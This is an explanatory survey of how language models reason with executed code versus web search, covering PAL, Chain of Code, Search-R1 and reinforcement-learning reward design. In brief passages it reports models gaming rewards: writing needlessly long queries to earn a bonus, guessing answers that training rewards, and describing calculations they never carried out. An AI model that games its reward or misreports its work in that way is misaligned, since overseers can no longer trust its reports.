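# Code as a formal representation of reasoning steps, compared with search-augmented reasoning, in language models

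## Reasoning steps, tools and what can be checked

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If a user asks for only the answer to a sum, the model has to produce it more or less at once. With chain of thought, the model first writes out its reasoning in ordinary language and then answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a chain of thought as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps". Wei and colleagues got models to produce one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems, from 16% to 47%, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Developers now train models to write such steps, the written record of which is called the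 trace, without examples.

Many current models can also pause mid-trace to use a tool. In code-integrated reasoning, the model writes code between passages of prose and sends it to an interpreter, a program outside the model that runs the code and returns its output or an error message. The model then continues from that result. In search-augmented reasoning, the model sends queries to a search engine and continues from the text it returns. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists web search and code execution as separate tools, though they look much alike from the outside because in both cases the model emits text, another system responds, and the model continues.

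Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* that a piece of code, unlike a search query, is itself a formal statement of a reasoning step. This difference matters most to someone who did not build the model and wants to know whether its reasoning is sound.

### Two weaknesses of reasoning in prose

Errors compound in long calculations. If each of *n* steps depends on the one before, and the model gets each step right with probability *p*, the whole chain is right with probability roughly *p*ⁿ. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, calculate this for a procedure of 196 steps. The chance of a correct result is about 14% at 99% accuracy per step, and about four in 100,000 at 95%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one.

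*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline directly. It gave 15 models two starting numbers and a written list of basic arithmetic operations to carry out in order, so the models only had to follow a given method. Average accuracy was 63% on lists of 5 steps and 20% on lists of 95. Several of the models are small, so the averages understate what the best ones can do, but some of the largest also fell by more than 55 percentage points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models could accurately perform either lookups or additions alone over long runs, but lost accuracy when they had to do both at once.

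Language models can get even a single addition wrong when the numbers are long. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits and to write only the answer. Most models made a noticeable share of errors even at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake, shifting one number a few places against the other and mishandling a carry, account for 92.4% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short Python script and erred only occasionally, when it did not call the tool or miscopied the number that the tool returned.

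Newer models make fewer mistakes. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, had models solve 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science both in prose and by writing a program. For models that can program competently, the two scores were within about three points of each other. Pai and Xian also found that a model could complete longer chains of steps than the *p*ⁿ formula would suggest. The model had to compute MD5, an algorithm that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 dependent tool calls while carrying four large numbers from call to call. With ordinary software doing the arithmetic, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b got the code exactly right in 21 of the 34 runs that finished on one provider's servers. By the formula, that implies an accuracy of nearly 99.8%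 per call. But another 71 runs on the same servers ended without any result, some of them development runs that the researchers had aborted, so these figures may overstate the model's reliability.

The other weakness is missing or outdated knowledge, which more careful reasoning does not fix. A model's built-in knowledge comes from its training text, which stops at some date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a release date of September 1, 2026 and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the model's knowledge was about two months old at release. On its support page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic warns that its models may not know of events after their cutoffs. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions whose answers change quickly. All 13 did better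 with web search, by 2 to 31 percentage points. The best of them, GPT-5.4, improved from 48.6% to 70.1%.

An interpreter addresses slips such as arithmetic errors, and a search engine addresses gaps in knowledge, which is also how Bai and colleagues divide the work. A model whose interpreter has no internet connection still needs search to find last week's election result, and it still has to add up any figures that a search returns. Published scores often don't separate the effects of the two tools. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents shows GPT-5.5 at 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines, and at 52.2% "with tools", but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from code and how much from search.

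### What makes a step formal

Suppose that a shopper has 40 euros and buys two tickets at 10 euros each. A model could work out what remains with a two-line program in Python, the programming language that models most often use for this purpose:

```python
left = 40 - 10 * 2
print(left)
```

The interpreter prints 20. The program is formal because Python's rules determine both what counts as a valid program and what a valid program does. If the closing bracket were missing, the interpreter would return a syntax error rather than infer what the author meant. Multiplication comes before subtraction, so the first line always means 40 minus 20. The name `left` is there only to help human readers, and the program would print the same number if the variable were renamed throughout.

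The same step in prose, "forty less ten times two", can correctly be read as 20 or 60. *Syntax and semantics*, a University of Vermont teaching page for programmers, gives a better-known example, "The turkey is ready to eat", which can mean that the turkey is ready to be eaten or that it is hungry. People normally use context to choose between such readings. By the definition in Roanoke College's *Formal and Natural Languages*, a statement in a formal language has "exactly one meaning, regardless of context".

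Python falls a little short of that, because the *Introduction* to its documentation gives formal rules only for how to split a program into symbols and how the symbols may combine. It describes the rest in English, which its author concedes "will leave room for ambiguities". In practice, a program means whatever a particular version of the interpreter does with it. For example, `print(7 / 2)` gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. This gap is a problem for proving theorems about programs, but it matters little for checking a model's arithmetic, because a checker who knows the version can run the same lines and look at the result.

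### The claim of Bai and colleagues

Bai and colleagues write that a key distinction between code-integrated reasoning and approaches such as reasoning with search engines is that "the generated code snippets serve as a formal ...". They add that code thereby connects natural-language reasoning with formal reasoning, and that it suits tasks that require algorithmic precision or symbolic manipulation.

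Snippets are clearly formal, apart from some details that Python's manual leaves open. The ticket program also seems to represent reasoning steps. Its first line states the inference that the shopper has the original sum less the price of two tickets, and a reader can find that inference in the code and dispute it. A query such as "museum ticket price Lyon" contains no inference. The model presumably reasoned that it needed a price and lacked one, but the query does not state that reasoning. No rule fixes what the query means, either, and the results depend on what the search engine has indexed and how it ranks pages that day.

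Calculator expressions and some search queries are also formal, so formality separates code from other tools less neatly than the claim suggests. `40 - 10 * 2` is just as formal on a calculator as in Python, although Bai and colleagues group calculators with search engines because a calculator takes only a mathematical expression. A program can also name intermediate values, repeat an operation a thousand times or handle different cases differently, so one snippet can hold several steps of an argument. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has a grammar and a defined meaning, as Python does. The contrast with code holds for free-text queries to a web search engine, which is the usual case.

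Bai and colleagues state the distinction as part of a definition and do not test it. They compare models that run code with models that reason only in prose, using five mathematical benchmarks, and none of the models uses a search engine. In their survey of the field, *Code to Think, Think to Code*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly say that code provides "verifiable execution paths" and forces a model to break a problem into parts, but they also cite work in which the benefit varied with the type of problem. Van Duijn and colleagues claim only that a formal language is less ambiguous than a natural one.

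### Four questions to ask of a step

An unambiguous step is easier to check than an ambiguous one, but "check" can mean several things. For any intermediate step, in code or in search, there are four questions to ask:

1. Does the step run, or (for a link or a source) resolve?
2. Is its output correct for what the model wrote?
3. Does it state the problem that the user asked?
4. Does the output justify the conclusion that the model drew from it?

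We can check that a web address opens, just as we can check that the ticket program runs, but some addresses don't open. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial research, found that addresses models gave from memory failed more often than addresses from search results, either because the model had invented them or because the site blocked automated visitors.

The program's output is also correct for the expression it contains, since 40 − 10 × 2 is 20, and anyone can confirm this by running it in Python. But if the user had asked how much two shoppers have left between them when each starts with 40 euros and buys one 10-euro ticket, the answer would be 60. The same two lines would still run and print 20. This is a formalisation error, a mistake in turning the question into code, so that the program solves a different problem. The interpreter gives no error message because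 it receives only the program, not the user's question. Of 615 wrong responses that Bai and colleagues' model gave to competition problems, 36.0% contained only code that ran without error. A search query can also misstate the question. Hu and colleagues describe queries that contain the wrong date and so send the search in the wrong direction.

A step can pass all of these checks and still not support the conclusion the model draws from it. For example, a program that evaluates *n*² + *n* + 41 for every whole number from 0 to 39 will correctly report that each result is prime. If the model then concludes that the formula always yields primes, its inference is wrong even though the program is correct, since *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The corresponding error in search is to retrieve the right page but answer from the wrong one. Hu and colleagues found that leading models often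 did this when the retrieved pages disagreed.

### Checking a step and checking an answer

All four questions are about individual reasoning steps, but most tests of language models check only the final answer. Much of their training also depends only on that answer. For example, Bai and colleagues gave their model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, regardless of what the intermediate code did.

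A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model's reasoning steps were sound than it may seem. Ran and colleagues gave models the same problems in two forms, one with four answer options and one that required a program to compute the result. After corrections for lucky guesses and near misses, scores were 12 to 39 points higher with the options, with the lower figures obtained after problems with faulty answer keys were removed. The responses show that this was partly because models often computed a badly wrong value, found that it was not among the options and picked the nearest one, which happened to be correct. Ran and colleagues also cite published cases in which a model described a calculation it had apparently never carried out, though in their own tests this was rare and occurred only in smaller models.

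Search has a similar problem, because a correct answer does not show that the retrieved pages produced it. The model may already know the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on the questions from four search benchmarks with every search tool switched off. On BrowseComp, a collection of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 from memory alone and gained another 49.4 points with search.

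A wrong answer can also follow a correct calculation. When Gemini's script added two numbers correctly and the model then miscopied the sum, a grader who saw only the answer would have recorded an arithmetic error. Pai and Xian could locate errors more exactly because MD5 prescribes every intermediate value, which let them compare each call with the correct one. In the failed runs, the tools never erred, but the model had passed them a wrong number, most often after putting the four values in the wrong order at the end of a round.

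Few questions come with a correct trace to compare against, so a second model usually judges the steps instead. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that these judges overlooked small factual errors in long passages and missed flaws of logic, such as an agent repeating a failed action without changing its approach. They were also markedly worse at locating the first error in the longest quarter of the traces. Rerunning a snippet of code doesn't require such a judge, but deciding whether the snippet answers the user's question still does.

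## How a model reasons with prose and executed code

Code-integrated reasoning is a loop, which Bai and colleagues write as four equations in the version of their paper published in March 2026:

```
R_t or C_t = f(Q, H_t)
O_t        = I(C_t)
H_(t+1)    = H_t ⊕ R_t ⊕ C_t ⊕ O_t
y          = f(Q, H_T)
```

Here `Q` is the question, `H_t` is the context at turn *t*, and `f` is the model. At each turn the model writes either prose, `R_t`, or code, `C_t`. The interpreter, `I`, runs the code and returns an output, `O_t`. The sign ⊕ means "followed by", so each turn adds the model's prose or code, and any interpreter output, to the context. After the last turn, *T*, the model writes its answer, `y`.

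The ticket problem needs only one pass. The model might write "Take the price of two tickets off the original sum" (`R_0`) and then the two-line program (`C_0`). The interpreter prints 20 (`O_0`). With all of this in its context, the model answers that the shopper has 20 euros left. If the program had contained a syntax error, `O_0` would have been an error message, and the model could have used it to correct the program.

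The equations in the May 2025 preprint had code and results but no prose step. Including one is more accurate, because the model often uses prose to work out what to calculate, and the interpreter never runs that prose.

Systems also differ in whether code snippets share a session. Many run each snippet in a fresh session, so every snippet has to define its own variables. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) kept one session open for the whole response, so later code could use earlier variables and functions. This reduces repeated code and errors, but rerunning the fifth snippet may require running the first four.

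### From a single program to a loop

Two papers from November 2022 introduced most of this method, though in both the interpreter normally ran only once, at the end. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few worked examples in which Python statements carried out the steps of the solution. The model then wrote a similar program for a new question, and the program's output was the answer. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, solved 72.0% of the GSM8K word problems with PAL and 65.6% with chain of thought.

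The gap between chain of thought and PAL was much wider with larger numbers. Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell to 23.1%, while PAL still solved 61.2%. They then compared the model's prose on 25 questions with and without the large numbers, and in 16 cases it was nearly identical. In those cases the model followed the same steps but got the arithmetic wrong, which is the kind of error an interpreter prevents.

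Another of their tests suggests that a program's value does not lie only in its formal content. Codex wrote better programs when the examples included ordinary words, even though variable names and comments do not affect what a program does. When the examples used single-letter variable names, Codex solved only 59.0% of word problems, less than the 63.1% it solved with chain of thought in that comparison. Adding explanatory comments to the single-letter code raised the score to 69.0%, and meaningful names raised it to 71.8%. Gao and colleagues used descriptive names to keep the code linked to the things in the question.

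In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested a similar method on five sets of word problems and three sets of questions about financial documents. With Codex, programs raised the average score from 56.7% to 68.9%. On FinQA, a financial set with many numbers in the millions, the score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. Programs could also use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to solve equations. For example, the model could write code relating an unknown interest rate to the amounts of money in a question, and SymPy would solve the resulting cubic equation.

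Chen, Ma and colleagues also tried correcting the equations in the model's prose with a calculator. This raised the GSM8K score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for programs. They attribute the small gain to their rigid procedure, which applied the calculator only after the model had written the text and missed many of the calculations. The result is therefore only weak support for the distinction that Bai and colleagues draw between code and calculators, since a model that could call a calculator at any point while writing might have done better.

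When given an instruction but no worked examples, the model sometimes put its reasoning in comments, which are lines that begin with `#` and that Python skips. Output full of comments looks like code, but it is no more formal than other prose. Researchers had to make the model less likely to produce the `#` character.

One of their datasets required a process close to the loop of Bai and colleagues. In a multiple-choice question about two trains, the program correctly calculated that they would meet after 2.05 hours, but the answer options were clock times. The model therefore received the program's output and converted 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. into 1:03 p.m. in prose. Gao and colleagues also noted that a program could be run in pieces, with each result returned to the model, but they used a single run for simplicity.

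### When Python cannot run a line

Some steps are hard to write as a program at all. Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, give the example of counting the sarcastic remarks in a text. The counting is easy to program, but nobody can write a short function that reliably recognises sarcasm. In their method, the model writes the program anyway and calls a function that doesn't exist. Here is a shortened version of another of their examples, which counts the fruits in a list:

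```python
items = {"orange": 1, "violin": 1, "peach": 2, "pepper": 1}
count = 0
for name, number in items.items():
    fruit = is_fruit(name)
    if fruit:
        count += number
```

Python runs the program line by line until it reaches `is_fruit`, which is undefined. The system then gives the language model the question, the earlier lines and the current value of each variable, and the model predicts the variables' values after that line. If the model sets `fruit` to true for the orange, Python resumes and adds 1 to the count. The executor, meaning whatever turns the trace into an answer, alternates between the interpreter and the model.

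The program gives 3 if a pepper is not a fruit and 4 if it is. Cooks would say 3 and botanists 4, and the code doesn't define "fruit". The loop and the addition are formal Python, but the `is_fruit` call is formal only in its syntax. Its result depends on how the model interprets "fruit" on that occasion. The code still isolates the judgement in one place, so a reader can see which item is open to dispute.

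Li, Liang and colleagues tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 kinds of task on which earlier language models had done poorly. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 84% with Chain of Code and 72% with chain of thought. The score was 48% when Python had to run the entire program and any failure counted as a wrong answer, because almost all the tasks that depended on understanding language failed. When the model simulated the code that Python couldn't run, the method did about as well as chain of thought on those tasks and much better on algorithmic ones.

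These scores came from prompts with three solved examples of the same kind of task. With examples from other tasks, the advantage with text-davinci-003 shrank to 61% against 55%, and a version of Google's PaLM 2 scored 47% with either method. The models of 2022 and 2023 could use code well when the prompt showed them what a program for that kind of problem looks like. Newer models learn much of this during training.

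### One problem, two programs

Bai and colleagues give an example of their trained model at work on a competition problem. It asks for the largest possible real part of

(75 + 117*i*)*z* + (96 + 144*i*)/*z*,

where *z* is a complex number with |*z*| = 4. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, the latter a multiple of *i*, the square root of −1. The condition |*z*| = 4 places *z* on a circle of radius 4 around zero, so we can write it as 4(cos θ + *i* sin θ) for some angle θ.

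Multiplying out the first term gives a real part of 300 cos θ − 468 sin θ. Dividing by *z* flips the sign of the angle, so the second term contributes 24 cos θ + 36 sin θ. Together they make

324 cos θ − 432 sin θ.

The maximum of *a* cos θ + *b* sin θ is √(*a*² + *b*²), which here is √(324² + 432²) = 540.

The model derived 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ in prose, and its program only evaluated the square root. The code formally states only the last step, but mistakes are most likely in the steps before it. If the model had failed to flip the sign of the angle in the second term, it would have arrived at 324 cos θ − 504 sin θ, and a program for the new square root would have printed about 599.2 without an error message.

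The model could instead have put the original expression into the code:

```python
import cmath
import math

def real_part(theta):
    z = 4 * cmath.exp(1j * theta)
    return ((75 + 117j) * z + (96 + 144j) / z).real

n = 1_000_000
best = max(real_part(2 * math.pi * k / n) for k in range(n))
print(round(best, 6))
```

In Python, `1j` is *i*, so `cmath.exp(1j * theta)` is cos θ + *i* sin θ. The program computes the real part at a million evenly spaced angles around the circle and prints the largest, 540.0.

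A reader can compare this program with the question directly. The four coefficients are the ones in the problem, the `4` is the condition on *z*, and `.real` and `max` correspond to "largest real part". The program doesn't need the trigonometric derivation, so it avoids any errors the model could make there. The same function can also check the derivation in the model's prose. Up to rounding error, `real_part(0)` gives 324 and `real_part(math.pi / 2)` gives −432. Because the real part always has the form *a* cos θ + *b* sin θ, these two values are enough to confirm the whole derivation. The version with the forgotten sign would fail at the second angle.

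The search only samples angles, so it does not prove that 540 is the exact maximum. This expression changes so smoothly that the true maximum is less than one hundred-millionth above the best sampled value, but the same method could miss the highest point of a function with narrow spikes. The prose derivation gives the exact value and explains it, so the most convincing trace would contain both the derivation and the search.

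Both programs formally represent reasoning steps, but one represents much more of the reasoning than the other. By running the code, a third party can check only the steps the model wrote into it, and giving the model an interpreter doesn't determine which steps it writes as code.

### Training a model to use an interpreter

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in how developers got models to use tools. At first they prompted already trained models with instructions and examples, as in PAL. Then they trained models on recorded examples of good tool use. More recently they have turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely.

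Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematical model with 7 billion parameters. The model attempted problems from a set of 38,000, and an interpreter ran its code as it worked. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a correct answer received the same reward whether the code only took a square root or encoded the whole problem.

After each batch of attempts, training adjusts the probability of every token that the model wrote. Bai and colleagues start from a standard objective, which for a single token is

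min(*s*·*A*, clip(*s*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·*A*).

Here *s* is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The advantage, *A*, is positive if the response did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The clip function limits *s* to a narrow range. For example, if ε is 0.2 and *A* is positive, raising the token's probability by more than 20% in one update does not increase the objective further. This prevents a few lucky answers from changing the model too abruptly.

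Adding an interpreter makes this kind of training less stable. Bai and colleagues report sudden collapses in reward and large swings in response length, and they made three changes to prevent them.

The system usually waits for the model to write a marker that opens an output block, then runs the code above it. But the model sometimes omits the marker, and the reasoning ends early. Bai and colleagues instead have the system look for the markers that open and close a Python block and run exactly the code between them.

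They also mask the tool's output. A response in this kind of training mixes text that the model wrote with text that the interpreter returned, and ordinary training would treat all of it as the model's own. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, explains that this would train the model on text it had no control over. The remedy is to give those tokens a weight of zero. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, write the masked loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, for the simpler case of training on recorded examples:

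loss = −(1/Σδⱼ) · Σ δⱼ log *P*(*x*ⱼ | all earlier tokens).

*P* is the probability that the model assigns to token *x*ⱼ. The factor δⱼ is 1 if the token belongs to the model's prose or code and 0 otherwise. In the ticket example, the 20 that the interpreter printed has a weight of 0, while the 20 in the model's sentence "the shopper has 20 euros left" has a weight of 1. Training can still teach the model to use the interpreter's 20, which remains in its input, but doesn't teach it to predict that number in the interpreter's place.

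How much masking matters seems to depend on the set-up. *Tool-Star* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use both Python and a search engine. Without the mask, its reward quickly collapsed to −1. The paper contrasts this with earlier results for a single tool and suggests that feedback from several tools makes training much less stable. But Li, Tang and colleagues, who used only Python, also report that masking made collapse much less likely. *Tool-Star* masks retrieved web text in the same way as Python's output, so the masking makes no use of the formality that distinguishes code from web pages.

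The last change is a limit on code calls that rises during training. Bai and colleagues let the model run code twice per response at the start and later raised the limit to four. They illustrate the reason with the problem of counting the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. With too few calls, the model uses code to find that 466 numbers are divisible by 3 or 5, but has to work out in prose how many are divisible by both. It gets 65 instead of 66 and answers 401. With a high limit from the start, it uses up its calls on needless programs, ends by counting the multiples of 75 and answers 13. A model trained with a rising limit makes two calls, subtracts 66 from 466 and correctly answers 400.

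Over 85% of the model's responses contained code early in training, and nearly all did by the end. The share of code that ran without error rose for about 100 training steps and then declined, even as the reward continued to rise. A reward based only on the final answer does not directly penalize code that fails to run.

Li, Tang and colleagues penalized a response when every code snippet in it failed, to stop the model from getting stuck in a cycle of failing programs. Their models already reasoned at length in prose, and often wasted effort by working through a long calculation in prose before running code for it, or by rechecking Python's correct results in prose afterwards. For 30 problems, the researchers inserted short hints into the model's reasoning where it began to do either. The hints discouraged the model from redoing Python's arithmetic but left it free to question the logic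 of its own code, which an interpreter does not check.

Most of this work concerns mathematics, but *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the training to 144 reasoning and planning tasks. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) argues that rigid patterns of tool use still hinder reasoning because they keep a model from using code for small intermediate steps. It trains models to separate calling the tool from running it.

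### Accuracy and length

Bai and colleagues tested their model on five mathematical benchmarks, which range from school competitions to olympiad-level problems. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and averaged the results, except on MATH500, the largest benchmark, where they took one response per problem. The table gives the results for three benchmarks and the average over all five.

| Model | Runs code | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlymMATH | Average of five |
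|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | No | 75.0% | 8.1% | 3.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Yes | 78.8% | 25.8% | 18.4% | 40.2% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | No | 79.2% | 31.3% | 11.3% | 39.3% |
| ToRL-7B | Yes | 83.8% | 37.9% | 28.5% | 50.5% |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | 86.4% | 42.3% | 31.6% | 52.7% |

The preprint gives the last average as 52.4%, but the five scores in it average 52.7%, the figure in the published version. That is 13.4 points above Oat-Zero-7B, the best of the models that reason only in prose. Different teams trained the two models in different ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of code alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct allows a closer comparison because it has scores both with and without an interpreter, and code raised its average by 12.9 points. ToRL-7B, which also learned to use code through reinforcement learning, came within 2.2 points of the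 new model. Most of the advantage over prose therefore seems to come from training with an interpreter, and only a small part from the particular methods of Bai and colleagues.

The gains were largest on hard problems. Code raised the Qwen model's score by 15 points on OlymMATH but by less than 4 on the easier MATH500. The model already solved three-quarters of the MATH500 problems in prose, so it had less room to improve.

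All of these are small models from 2024 and 2025, and their scores are weak evidence of what larger models can do. Li, Tang and colleagues list a score of 98.4% on AIME 2024 for OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that can use tools. The differences between the small models are useful evidence about the method, but a stronger model that makes fewer mistakes when reasoning in prose may gain less from an interpreter on the same problems.

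Code also made responses shorter. The model of Bai and colleagues used about 1,700 tokens per response, against about 13,800 for a model that reasons at length in prose. A single line of code can replace pages of written calculation, but the prose model was also more accurate, so part of the saving may reflect less thorough reasoning. Li, Tang and colleagues provide a better test. In their study, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 77.5% on five benchmarks when reasoning in prose. After training on 30 annotated solutions, it averaged 77.8% with code and used about 30% fewer tokens. A simpler method, which only added a sentence at the start encouraging the model to use Python, reached 81.8%. Further training raised the annotated version to 81.3%, still no better than the simpler method.

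### Which traces work

In June 2026, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues compared three models of similar size on SymBench, a collection of symbolic tasks covering mathematics, logic, ordering and spatial puzzles, among others. With an interpreter, Qwen3-8B solved 66.5% of the tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%. Final scores don't show what a good trace contains, so a larger language model then checked the traces for four habits: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, splitting a problem into smaller goals, and working backward from the desired result.

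All three models split problems into smaller goals, but the best one, Qwen3-8B, used three other habits more often than the weaker models. It checked results and worked backward in at least 96% of its responses. It abandoned a failing approach in 44%, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5 and 7% for Llama. But the models differ in many other ways, and a comparison of only three can't show that these habits caused the higher score.

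Payoungkhamdee and colleagues therefore tried to teach the habits. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite example solutions to display all four, trained models on the rewritten examples, then applied reinforcement learning. Compared with the same training on the original examples, this raised the average score over three mathematical benchmarks from 44.7% to 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 51.6% to 52.8% for a version of that model specialised in code. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three models, the average fell from 74.0% to 65.6%.

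Qwen3-8B learned the intended habits, so a failure to learn them doesn't explain the drop. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suspect that the new examples disrupted ways of reasoning the model already had. After training on them, the model wrote much shorter responses than before and used fewer words such as "wait" and "check", which often accompany a change of approach. When the first stage of training started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not gone through its developer's later training, the rewritten examples improved the result by about 7% on average.

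They also tried prompting longer reasoning directly. When Qwen3-8B was about to stop thinking and write its code, they replaced the stop signal with a single word. Doing this twice with "let", a word that often introduces a definition, raised its score by 1.2 points in mathematics and 3.2 in optimisation. "Wait" improved none of the six categories, and on the smaller Qwen3-4B all three words they tried mostly lowered the scores.

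## How a model reasons with a search engine, and how well its citations hold

A model that reasons with a search engine follows nearly the same loop as one that runs code. In the equations of Bai and colleagues, a query replaces the code `C_t`, a search engine replaces the interpreter `I`, and the output `O_t` is the text it finds. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use this loop, and many later methods start from its design.

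### The loop of Search-R1

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The model first writes that it needs to identify the father of modern experimental psychology, then writes a query with those words between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the system pauses the model, runs the search and adds the retrieved passages to the context. One passage names Wilhelm Wundt and lists Maximilian Wundt as a parent, so the model answers "Maximilian Wundt". If the passages had named only Wilhelm, the model could have searched again for Wilhelm's parents.

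The instructions in Search-R1 tell the model to reason whenever it receives new information and to answer when it needs nothing more. They allow any number of searches. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the system inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets it continue. The process ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an older method than search-augmented reasoning, usually searches once, with the user's question as the query, and the model answers from the results. *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs* (Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether earlier reasoning or evidence can change a later decision, such as what to search for or when to stop.

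Jin and colleagues' search engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia rather than the live web, and returned three passages per query. The best version of their 7-billion-parameter model answered 43.1% of questions correctly, averaged over seven question sets. The same family of models scored 30.4% with RAG, and 27.6% after similar reinforcement learning on the same questions without search. The comparison with the 27.6% score better isolates the effect of search, because the RAG model had no such training. With 3 billion parameters, the best version scored 33.6%, against 27.0% for RAG.

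### What the reward measures

During training, Search-R1 gives a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the reference answer is "Maximilian Wundt", for example, "Wilhelm's father, Maximilian" earns 0. The reward does not depend on the queries, the passages, or whether the passages support the answer. Jin and colleagues kept it this simple partly because training a separate model to judge responses would take more computation and add complexity.

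A model can therefore earn rewards for guessing. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked 9,000 training questions against the 2018 copy of Wikipedia and found that it lacked documents needed for 3,321 of them. A model in training with Search-R1's reward still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, and 831 of them on every attempt. Most of these answers probably came from memory, though another page may sometimes have contained the same fact. This kind of training learns from the contrast between successful and failed attempts, which the 831 questions didn't provide. The other 866 did, so training may have reinforced lucky guesses on them.

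Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 percentage points, more than the differences between the four training methods that Zhao and colleagues compared. They also found that a model trained with the plain reward retrieved 37.2% of the relevant evidence, compared with 41.7% for its untrained counterpart, so rewarding correct answers did not make the model better at finding evidence.

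### Rewards for single searches

Much of the work in 2026 tries to reward each search separately. Liang and colleagues score a search by how much its results raise the model's confidence in the correct answer, *a*\*, compared with random documents:

IG = log *P*(*a*\* | retrieved documents) − average log *P*(*a*\* | random documents).

IG stands for information gain. The rest of the trace up to that point is the same in both terms, and each logarithm is averaged over the tokens of the answer. In the Wundt example, the two terms are −1.82 and −3.54, so the search scores 1.72. This means the retrieved documents made each token of the right answer about 5.6 times as probable, on a geometric average. Training adds a bonus based on this score to the tokens of the query, while the rest of the response gets only the ordinary reward.

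The score is misleading when the model already knows the answer. For the question of when the Eiffel Tower was completed, a sensible query returned a passage that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The passage made the model slightly less confident in 1889 than random documents did, so the search scored −0.24. Liang and colleagues therefore treat scores between −0.5 and 0.5 as zero. They also shrink negative scores to a tenth of their size, because full penalties taught the model to avoid searching. They divide the bonus by the length of the query, because the model otherwise wrote needlessly long queries, which earned a larger total bonus.

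With these corrections, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.0% on the seven question sets, against 40.3% without the search reward. On the sets that need only a single fact, where one search is enough, it averaged 1.3 searches per question, compared with 2.0 for a similar method that rewards only whole responses.

Other methods define a useful search differently. *SmartSearch* (2026) scores each query for novelty and usefulness. *OASES* (2026) rewards a search for how much it improves the model's ability to answer from the information collected so far. *EG-GRPO* (2026) describes a method called STAMP, which credits the first search that finds a piece of supporting evidence.

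It is unclear how widely such rewards help. Zhao and colleagues compared the plain reward with three methods that give credit to individual steps, using the same data and software. The plain reward did best in three of five set-ups. They did not test Liang and colleagues' IG-Search, but one of the three methods, IGPO, is related to it. IGPO differs by comparing the model's confidence before and after each turn. It scored 49.1% with one model, almost level with the plain reward, but 29.7% with another, where the plain reward reached 45.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's confidence was too poor a guide to what it had learned from a search. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) adds that earlier step-level methods had not been tried on questions that take dozens of searches, where they should matter most.

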